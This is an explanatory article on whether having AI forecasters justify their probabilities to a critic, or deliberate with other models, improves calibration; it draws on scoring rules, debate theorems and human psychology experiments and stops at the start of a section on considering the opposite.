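# Does making AI systems justify forecasts to a critic improve their calibration?

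## Calibration, and what it means to justify a forecast to a critic

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that a ceasefire holds until June. People have long made such forecasts about weather, elections, markets and wars, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now make them too. A typical system searches the news, reasons in writing and then states a probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as competitive with expert human forecasters.

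The forecasting model writes down the reasons for its forecast (the rationale), and a critic, either a person or another model, points out what looks wrong. The forecaster then defends its number or changes it. This is meant to catch unexamined assumptions, but it may only make the forecaster better at defending its first answer. Telling which has happened requires careful scoring.

### Scoring a probability

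A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome can rarely show that a forecast was wrong. Even with perfect calibration, events given a 70% chance fail to happen about 30% of the time. Overconfident forecasters state probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their record warrants, while underconfident forecasters stay too close to 50%.

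Calibration alone is cheap. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. What this person lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Many papers call it "resolution".)

The usual measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat as the mark of an uninformed forecast in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of questions about future events. The score is strictly proper, meaning that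 a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. Some tournament papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.

Counting correct yes-or-no calls ignores most of the information in a probability forecast. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) imagine an event whose true probability is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% are both predicting "yes", so they will be right equally often, but the first has a better expected Brier score (0.24 versus 0.40).

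The score to beat can be lower than 0.25. If a fifth of the events in a set happen, saying "20%" every time scores 0.16 without any knowledge of the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a constant forecast of this kind as its reference on questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on events. The constant forecast scored about 0.216. Four Claude models without web search scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast.

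Log loss, the main alternative to the Brier score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.69 for giving 50% to an event that then happens, 4.6 for giving it 1%, and infinite for giving it 0%, whereas the Brier score for a question is never more than 1. This difference matters when evaluating critics because the damage people fear from them is in forecasts near 0% or 100%.

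Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration but not discrimination. The researcher sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. An ECE of 0.20 means that stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by 20 percentage points on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the value depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries, and that always stating the overall average, as the 30% rain forecaster does, pushes it towards zero.

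### Murphy's split

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score breaks into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines all three terms using the same bins. Miscalibration is the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, averaged over forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each bin's observed frequency and the overall frequency in the whole set, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. ECE is the miscalibration term with absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

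Suppose a forecaster answers 200 questions. It gives 90% to 100 of them, and 70 of those events happen. It gives 10% to the other 100, and 30 of those happen. In each group the stated number is 20 points off, so miscalibration is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. In each group the frequency lies 20 points from the overall 50%, so discrimination is 0.04 as well. Uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score comes to 0.25, no better than a constant 50%. Here is what several critics could do to it:

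| What happens | Stated | Came true | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Critic only moves the numbers | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Critic finds a missed fact | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Critic talks the forecaster up | 95% / 5% | 70% / 30% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
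| Missed fact found, forecaster turns certain | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | infinite |
| Forecaster retreats to 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

When the critic finds a fact the forecaster missed, some questions move between groups. Ten events that will not happen leave the high-probability group, and ten that will happen join it. Changing the probability assigned to each group could not do this, because the same questions would stay together.

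The last two rows show that accuracy and calibration can change independently. When the forecaster learns the fact and then becomes certain, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.20 but its miscalibration stays the same. When it instead forecasts 50%, its miscalibration falls to zero with no change in its Brier score. Accuracy and calibration also diverge in real data. Yang and colleagues scored the prices of a prediction market alongside five highlighted models. The market's Brier score of 0.187 was better than those of all but one of the models, but its ECE of 0.069 was the worst of the six.

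The split can also show why one arrangement scored worse than another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested several arrangements of one Claude model on 100 resolved Polymarket questions. Three copies that read and criticised one another's forecasts scored 0.170, worse than the 0.159 scored by the plain average of three independent copies. Miscalibration was 0.020 in both arrangements, so the difference came from discrimination, which was 0.100 with criticism and 0.110 without, rather than from the copies talking each other into overconfidence. With 100 questions spread over ten bins, these figures are shaky, and the difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant.

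Yang and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI forecasting concentrates on a single measure, often the Brier score or plain accuracy. If a study reports only that the Brier score improved after critique, readers can't tell whether calibration improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### Three effects and five procedures

An exchange with a critic can improve the forecaster's probability estimate, improve the estimate of someone reading the exchange, or reveal an error, such as a misread deadline or an outdated fact. Any of these can happen without the others. A critic may find a real mistake that barely changes the probability, or a reader may sensibly discount a forecast that the forecaster refuses to change.

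Poorly calibrated probabilities from an AI can still improve the calibration of the people who see them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment, with no critic involved, in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised alongside an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then judged new images without it. One group saw the classifier's probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy. A second saw its original, more cautious probabilities, which understated its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no verdicts. Only the second group became better calibrated. Its miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.041, with no greater gain in discrimination than the other groups.

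The procedures that researchers call justification or critique differ in which of these effects they could plausibly have.

In the lightest form of justification, the forecaster writes a rationale and nobody replies. Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, works this way: each model submits a probability with a short rationale, and only the probability is scored. Any improvement in the probability has to come from writing the rationale. For people, that may depend on whether they expect to be graded on the quality of their reasoning (process accountability) or the accuracy of their forecast (outcome accountability). The rationale gives readers something to inspect, but a fluent one can raise confidence in a bad forecast as easily as in a good one.

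In self-critique, a model criticises its own answer and revises it. This can catch arithmetic errors or a misread question. But unless the model searches again, it gains no new facts, and the critic has the same blind spots as the forecaster.

An outside critic, whether a person or a different model, may have information the forecaster lacks. In principle, this procedure has the best chance of finding errors, provided the critic can check claims rather than only react to the prose.

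In deliberation, several forecasters read one another's rationales and then revise their forecasts, with no single critic and no assigned sides. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Each model then received all three forecasts with their reasoning, along with instructions to criticise the arguments, look for new ones and explain any change. When the three models were different and shared the same information, the log loss of the group's median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481 after deliberation, but the calibration curves showed no systematic change. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Many papers call this kind of procedure "debate", as in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's "peer-critique debate".

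In debate in the stricter sense, two parties argue opposite assigned sides, usually before a judge who supplies the probability. Neither party has to believe its side, so there may be no forecaster's probability to improve. Debate could still improve the judge's probability, and it could also expose errors, because each side has a reason to look for the other's. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues one assigned side to the judge with no opponent.

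### Recalibration, the cheap rival

Recalibration could do the work of the critic in the table who turned 90% into 70%. It applies a fixed formula to finished probabilities to correct a known bias, with no new reasoning. Platt scaling, the common version, converts the probability to log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p), multiplies by a constant, sometimes adds another, and converts back. A multiplier below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a multiplier above 1 pushes them away from 50%. In the 200-question example, a multiplier of about 0.39 turns 90% and 10% into 70% and 30%. The formula leaves forecasts in the same order, so it cannot supply the missed fact.

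Recalibration can still improve forecasts a great deal. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models solving olympiad mathematics problems. The models stated 79% confidence on average but were right 52% of the time. On problems outside the fitting data, a fitted correction reduced ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 and improved the Brier score by almost a third, to 0.208. The models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones barely changed. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which covers forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed, DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials and did worse than the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.223 against 0.193. Platt scaling reduced DeepSeek's score to 0.148.

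The closest thing to a direct contest between formula and critic is in the report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI lab. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, generated ten independent forecasts for each question in a ForecastBench set. Their plain average scored 0.1140. A supervisor model that read all ten and reasoned its way to a forecast of its own did worse, at 0.1168; it tended to overweight outlying opinions. A supervisor that picked out the disagreements and ran searches to settle them reached 0.1125. Applying Platt scaling to the plain average, with a multiplier of √3 taken from earlier work, reached 0.1076. So the formula gained about four times as much as the critic that looked things up, and the critic that only read made matters worse. (The finished system uses both the searching supervisor and the formula.)

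Recalibration requires knowing the bias. Alur and colleagues' multiplier pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 because their models hedged, but the mathematics models of Jiang and colleagues needed the opposite correction. When Yuan and colleagues tried Platt scaling on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Refitting the formula requires resolved questions from the same domain. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), scaling cut the Brier scores of untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but the paper treats this result as a bound, not a method ready for use, because of that requirement. A formula can also improve calibration without producing useful estimates. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling and a similar formula often cut calibration error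 from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but Brier scores stayed high.

Some evidence suggests that rationales contain information a formula cannot use. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on clusters of related questions. The reviser cut the Brier score by 9.3% when given the forecaster's reasoning and by 2.7% without it. But simply averaging ten fresh runs of the forecaster cut the score by 6.6%. Averaging is therefore another simple alternative to critique, and any critique procedure that calls the model several times may be benefiting from the repetition.

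### Exposure or rationalization

The case for critics, which can be called the exposure hypothesis, is that writing out the reasons for a forecast reveals assumptions the forecaster never stated, such as that a vote will take place on the scheduled day. The critic then attacks a weak assumption, and the forecaster corrects the probability. If so, discrimination should rise, as in the 80%/20% row of the table, because each discovered error moves the forecast on a particular question in the right direction. The gain should be largest where the critic named a mistake that someone can check, and it should survive recalibration of the forecasts from before and after the exchange. Nobody should be able to predict the direction of the revisions, since a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of its own next revision (the martingale property).

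On the rationalization hypothesis, the forecaster chooses a number first and then finds reasons to support it. When asked to justify the forecast, they produce more reasons on the same side and treat these as further evidence. This predicts the pattern in the 95%/5% row, where probabilities move towards 0 and 1, discrimination stays the same and miscalibration grows. Log loss should rise more than the Brier score (by 22% against 9% in the example). Revisions should favour what the forecaster already believed, a pattern known as belief entrenchment, and readers should become more confident whether or not the forecast is good. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports one observation that fits this. When a model wrote a rationale before choosing "Yes" or "No", the writing often strengthened its preference for one answer and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. However, no critic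 was involved, and a model that had worked out the right answer would also move its probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Headline scores will not always separate the two hypotheses, because rationalization can improve them too. Suppose a forecaster hedges by giving 60% and 40% to groups of events that happen 70% and 30% of the time. Empty encouragement that moves its forecasts to 70% and 30% improves its Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21. A critic who answers every forecast with "are you sure?" may similarly move an overconfident forecaster from 90% to 70%, improving the score from 0.25 to 0.21 without exposing any assumptions. Evidence that exposing assumptions helped would be a rise in discrimination or a gain that recalibration cannot reproduce, preferably with a record of the errors the critic found.

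## What theory says about when argument can improve a probability

### Revisions that nobody can predict

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding until June, and a critic is about to compare that forecast with the latest field reports. The forecaster sees a 75% chance that the reports show no troop movements, which would raise its forecast to 70%, and a 25% chance that they do show them, which would lower it to 30%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, the same as its current forecast. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger. A rational forecaster always expects no change in its own forecast on average, which is called the martingale property. If the average were 66%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 66%.

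The check is still worth making because it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.21 and tends to move the forecast towards the truth. Someone who knew that the ceasefire would hold would expect the forecast to average 65% after the check, and someone who knew that it would collapse would expect 52.5%. The forecaster can't use this to adjust its forecast in advance because it doesn't know the outcome.

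Suppose that on many questions a forecaster first says 60% and then, after defending its number, always ends at 75%. At least one of the two sets of forecasts must be miscalibrated, but only the outcomes can show which. If 75% of the events happen, the first forecast was too cautious, and the argument improved the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. If 60% happen, the first forecast was right, and the argument worsened the score from 0.24 to 0.2625.

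He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the property to build a test that needs no outcomes. They fit a straight line through many revisions:

revision = slope × initial forecast + constant + error

The score is the slope, which should be zero for a rational forecaster. With a slope of 0.2 and no average movement at 50%, forecasts of 70% rise to 74% and forecasts of 30% fall to 26%. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, and they found it across many models and tasks. But the slope would also be positive if a hedging forecaster rightly made more extreme forecasts, or if Platt scaling were applied with a multiplier above 1. The slope also does not detect when a critic leads the forecaster to raise every forecast by five points, because the constant absorbs this.

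### Deliberation as vote counting

The best-known theorem in this area concerns how much belief a group of models places in the correct answer, rather than calibration. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) study deliberation (which they call debate), in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again.

In their model, each copy's belief is a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that a copy gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, this is a Dirichlet-categorical model, in which the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights and then draws an answer from those probabilities.) After each round, a copy counts how many times each answer appears among its own answer and those of the copies it is connected to, and adds that count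 to the answer's weight.

Take five identical copies with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each believes the right answer at 60%. On average three of the five answer correctly. The weights become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 60%. A lucky round with five correct answers gives weights of 8 and 2, or 80%, while a round with only one gives 4 and 6, or 40%. In general, if a copy has total weight A and belief p, and hears from N copies whose average belief is also p, then

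expected new belief = (A × p + N × p) / (A + N) = p

So even an onlooker who knows the right answer can't expect the group to move towards it. This result is much worse than in the ceasefire example, where the check tended to bring the forecast closer to the truth.

Choi and colleagues measure accuracy, but their model also implies that when a belief shifts randomly without getting closer to the truth on average, its expected Brier score worsens by the variance of the shifts. In the example, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.172 after one round. Averaging the five beliefs afterwards doesn't help, because all five copies saw the same votes and their beliefs shifted together.

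Majority voting without discussion does better than deliberation. If five copies of a model each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting amplifies whichever answer the copies are more likely to give. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76.9% for majority voting, 73.8% for the best version of deliberation and 72.1% for a single copy.

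The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies whose answers it receives, counting itself among them. Identical copies that all receive one another's answers meet this condition. A model that only rereads its own earlier answers also meets it, so the theorem covers this simple form of self-critique. The condition can fail when copies receive answers from only some of the others, as when three are arranged in a line and the middle one receives answers from both ends. It can also fail when the models differ.

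The assumption about how beliefs change matters more. A copy adds 1 for an answer whether the argument behind it is a decisive proof or a blunder. The theorem therefore describes forecasters who respond to the number of people on each side and ignore what they say, which is not how a critic is supposed to work. Choi and colleagues' own figures are mixed on whether real models behave this way. They describe average accuracy over five rounds as "essentially flat", and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, Qwen did stay at 79%. But on formal logic its accuracy fell from 49% to 40%, which looks more like harm than random variation.

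### When the better argument carries more weight

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares Choi and colleagues' theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that appears to contradict it. Hu and colleagues proved that deliberation can beat a majority vote. If one response in the pool fits the truth strongly, expected correctness in the next round is higher than it would be without that response. The two results are compatible because they model participants differently. Hu and colleagues' participants infer the truth from the responses, so a good response can pull the others towards it, while Choi and colleagues' participants count how many responses favour each answer.

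Several later papers keep the counting model but add something that favours the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each model's answer by its stated confidence. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones on average. If right answers count for 1.5 and wrong ones for 1 in the five-copy example, a typical round with three right answers lifts the belief in the right answer from 60% to 65%. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead adds a private critique that each model forms from the discussion, and the expected belief also rises if training has aligned that critique with the truth.

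These proofs assume the conditions that produce the improvement. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, deliberation helps only if stated confidence already tracks correctness, and they had to train their models to meet that condition. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect argument to calibrate an uncalibrated model's confidence.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for how good a critic has to be. It models checking as adding weight to the candidate answers. Belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the added weight is larger than the current belief in it, so a forecaster who is confident and mostly correct needs a very good critic. For example, if a group gives the right answer a 60% probability, a check that favours it 55% to 45% lowers that probability, even though the check is better than a coin toss.

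*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reaches a similar threshold from the rates at which criticism corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones. If a round of criticism corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the break-even accuracy is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, and one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. This assumes that the two rates are constant, but they probably depend on how many others agree and how hard the question is. Still, it explains how the same critic could help a weak forecaster and hurt a strong one.

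The neutral case doesn't seem to hold for some models. Under one protocol, Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift with Qwen2.5-3B, but a persistent gain over voting with the newer Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues' theorem is a useful default for participants who can't tell good reasons from bad ones, but it doesn't apply to all argument.

### Information that talk cannot add

A second argument against deliberation uses the data-processing inequality from information theory, and doesn't depend on how anyone updates. Under this inequality, a summary computed from a report can't contain more information about the events than the report does. Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

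Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies this to models that repeatedly rewrite one another's output. Evidence goes in at the start, the first answers depend on the evidence, the second answers depend on the first, and so on. Information about the evidence can then only stay the same or shrink. Shin lists four conditions:

- every step uses the same model;
- the system supplies the evidence once and never again;
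- each step depends only on the output of the previous step;
- the procedure treats all participants alike.

The inequality assumes only that each step reads the previous step's output and nothing else. Shin notes that mixing in different models doesn't restore information lost along the chain. Showing the evidence again breaks the chain, so the inequality doesn't apply to the many forecasting systems that keep the articles available throughout. It also concerns information about the evidence, not about whether the event will happen. It does describe reasoning that drifts away from its sources well. In one arrangement that Shin tested, debate kept 88% of the baseline accuracy in checking scientific claims, while an automated score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%.

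Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the participants' private evidence adds nothing about the outcome beyond what they all share, no conversation between them can add anything either. An ideal reader of the shared evidence would forecast the outcome equally well without the transcript. This holds however often the participants reread the articles, but it assumes that nobody can consult an outside source and that the reader extracts everything from the evidence.

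Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, use the inequality to ask what forecasters should send one another. A revised forecast can't contain more information about the outcome than the forecaster's own evidence and the messages it received contain together. A yes-or-no vote carries at most one bit. A bare probability carries more, but doesn't reveal which document caused a disagreement. A rationale that cites its documents can pass on the documents themselves, so forecasters have a good theoretical reason to exchange rationales as well as probabilities.

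None of this shows that a critic is useless, for three separate reasons.

**Calibration can improve without new information.** In the earlier 200-question example, moving the overconfident forecasts of 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% removed the miscalibration. The forecasts carried about 0.12 bits of information about each outcome both before and after the change, because anyone who knew the forecaster's record could already have translated 90% into 70%. The inequality limits discrimination but not calibration, so a critic with no new facts can still help by correcting overconfidence, as recalibration does.

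A language model may not have used all the information it has. The theorems compare conversation with an ideal reader, but language models misread deadlines, overlook articles and fail to recall facts from training. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts that a limited model can improve by doing more computation on the same evidence, and that conversation is one way to do this. The inequality does not show whether conversation works better than drawing more samples.

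*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) offers some evidence that deliberation brings out unexpressed beliefs. Three copies of a model ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms, and each copy repeatedly saw one neighbour's answer. In some runs, confidence in the right disease rose above the highest value any copy had started with, which averaging alone could not produce. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each copy has a hidden belief that keeps pulling its answers towards that belief. For Llama-3.1-70B, a mathematical model with such hidden beliefs explained 44% of the variation in revisions in runs not used to fit it, against about 5% for simple averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The study covered only ten diseases, and confidence would also rise above its starting point if a copy simply grew surer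 of its leading answer, so the result is consistent with both recovered knowledge and rationalization.

**A critic with a search tool can add new evidence.** The outcome theorem no longer applies once new evidence arrives. This may be why only one of the two supervisors in Alur and colleagues' system, the one that ran searches, beat the plain average. Some pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example equivalent to asking whether three coin tosses produced an odd number of heads. Knowing any two of the tosses doesn't help, but knowing all three gives the answer. But access to the right facts isn't enough, because one participant has to mention them and another has to understand why they matter. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the relevant facts among copies of a model on a test called Hidden Profile, their debates scored below random guessing among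 the four options.

### A critic that is a copy of the forecaster

Li and colleagues also derive a formula for how similar two forecasters' errors will be when they share some of their evidence. Let s be the shared part, from 0 to 1. Each forecaster's error is a mixture:

error = s × (error from shared evidence) + (1 − s) × (error from private evidence)

Assume that the private errors are unrelated to each other and to the shared error, and that private errors have the same variance V_private for everyone. Write V_shared for the variance of the shared error. Only the shared part contributes to the covariance between two forecasters, which is s² × V_shared. Each forecaster's own variance is s² × V_shared + (1 − s)² × V_private. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

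correlation = s² V_shared / (s² V_shared + (1 − s)² V_private)

With equal variances, the formula gives these values. The last column follows from the standard formula for the variance of an average.

| Shared part of the evidence | Correlation of errors | Error variance left after averaging two forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand forecasters would leave half of the error variance in place.

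A critic that is a copy of the forecaster and reads the same articles belongs in the top row. It makes the same errors in the same direction, so its own analysis gives no basis for an objection. Real copies differ a little because language models sample their words at random. A copy may therefore catch an arithmetic slip that it did not make itself, but averaging several independent runs also removes such slips.

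Giving the critic different articles helps, though probably less than the formula suggests. Two copies of a model learned from the same training data, so they are likely to misread different articles in similar ways. If their private errors correlate at 0.6, the correlation in the middle row rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and in the bottom row from 0 to 0.6. Li and colleagues show that splitting the evidence still reduces error in this case, but by less. They define error as the gap between forecast and outcome. Luck in the outcome affects this gap for every forecaster, so the gaps stay correlated even when forecasters share no evidence. The formula makes more sense if error is the gap between a forecast and the best probability that all the evidence would support. The formula also doesn't imply that sharing nothing is best, since two people with no common background may not understand each other's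 arguments. In Li and colleagues' forecasting tests, sharing anywhere from 30% to 70% of the evidence worked about equally well, and sharing all of it was clearly worse.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a passage supported a claim, with one instructed to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. Their errors were strongly correlated despite the different roles, and their second-round arguments added little to their first. Rewriting the roles also helped little, with 49 of 120 test items staying wrong under every version of the instructions. The panel differed from a single model mainly in its threshold for accepting a claim, but the single model was GPT-5 mini, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than the discussion. A different threshold could in principle improve calibration, but the copies'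 stated confidence remained poorly calibrated. They were right about 58% of the time when at least 90% confident and 63% of the time when 60% to 70% confident.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a psychological reason why a critic might help even without new information. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, both to convince other people and to decide whether to be convinced by them. Speakers gain from finding reasons for their own side, but they needn't work hard on those reasons because listeners will point out the flaws. Listeners should be more demanding because they need to avoid being misled. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should produce lazy, one-sided arguments but judge other people's arguments fairly well.

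Research on group problem-solving supports this view. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a version of Wason's selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 75% of groups. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, 2016) tested the asymmetry more directly. Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers, then judged explanations presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

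Critics have attacked the theory's evolutionary part. In a commentary published with the 2011 paper, the psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is for thinking as well as arguing, since people also use it to plan and to imagine consequences. Mercier and Sperber accept that people reason alone but claim that this is a side use, which would explain why solitary reasoning so often produces better excuses for a first guess. The dispute matters little for forecasting, because the asymmetry could be real whatever its origin.

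A more damaging objection is that people also judge arguments unfairly. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Mercier and Sperber reply that people with a settled opinion are producing counterarguments in such cases rather than evaluating, so they show the bias that people have when they produce arguments. This may be right, but a forecaster who has just published 80% and now faces a critic also has a position to defend, so the same bias could affect them. The theory gives more reason to expect good judgment from a third person who reads the exchange and has no forecast of their own.

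Discussion can also make groups more extreme. Mercier and Sperber argue that this happens mostly when the members already agree, because everyone then gives reasons for the same side and nobody objects. If so, a forecaster may do worse with a critic who shares their opinion than with no critic.

Forecasts are also harder to check than the card puzzle. Once somebody explains the puzzle, the others can see that the answer is right, but nobody can demonstrate in March that a ceasefire has a 60% chance of lasting until June. One reply is that forecasts often rest on claims that people can check, such as the date of a vote or the wording of a rule. If so, argument should help with those claims, but much less with turning the facts into a probability.

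Mercier and Sperber's theory is about people, and a language model may not be better at judging arguments than at producing them. Such a model would lack the ability that, in their account, makes human argument worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who argue that models, unlike human groups, struggle to recognise and disregard poor contributions.

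## Experiments on people who must give reasons for their judgments

If Mercier and Sperber are right, asking people to justify an answer should improve their judgment little, because they will give supporting reasons they had already thought of. Asking them for reasons against their answer should help more. Psychologists had tested both approaches three decades earlier, using quiz questions.

### Reasons for and against one's own answer

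Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For ten more questions of matched difficulty, they first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes per question.

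Koriat and colleagues split the Brier scores into Murphy's three terms:

| | Ordinary answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Miscalibration | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.221 |

After people listed reasons, miscalibration fell by about three-quarters, which accounts for a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from better discrimination and slightly more right answers, but neither change was statistically significant. The share of right answers affects the score's uncertainty term because each probability concerns whether the person's own answer is right.

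Feedback alone can improve calibration about as much as giving reasons, which helped the people who filled in the grid even without feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 12 people by showing them their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. On questions of similar difficulty, miscalibration fell from 0.015 to 0.005, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. These people were in effect recalibrating themselves, and the benefit didn't carry over to tasks with different content.

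A second experiment tested the two kinds of reasons separately. Two hundred people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. They answered 30 more by choosing an answer, writing down one or two reasons and only then giving a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting its answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Miscalibration barely changed among people who wrote a supporting reason (0.020 to 0.018). It fell from 0.015 to 0.009 among those who wrote an objection, the only significant change in the three groups. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing a supporting reason is roughly what people do anyway when they judge how likely they are to be right.

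The results for the group that wrote one supporting reason and one objection are harder to interpret. Koriat and colleagues treat them as a failure, and suggest that people who had just written a supporting reason went on to write weak objections that only qualified it. But this group's miscalibration fell from 0.012 to 0.006, which wasn't statistically significant but was as large a drop as in the group that wrote only objections. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, didn't improve. The experiments are fairly good evidence that supporting reasons alone don't help, but weak evidence that they reduce the benefit of an objection written beside them.

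People also found it hard to think of objections. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant when they were included.

It is less clear how the objections worked. If people weighed them, a strong objection should have lowered confidence more than a weak one. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against that answer (−0.02) or for the other one (0.00). Koriat and colleagues infer that having to look for objections lowers confidence, whatever the objections are. This is more like the effect of a critic who answers every forecast with "are you sure?" than that of one who exposes a bad assumption. However, people who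 found a strong objection may have switched answers before giving a probability, and the correlations would not show this.

### Considering the opposite

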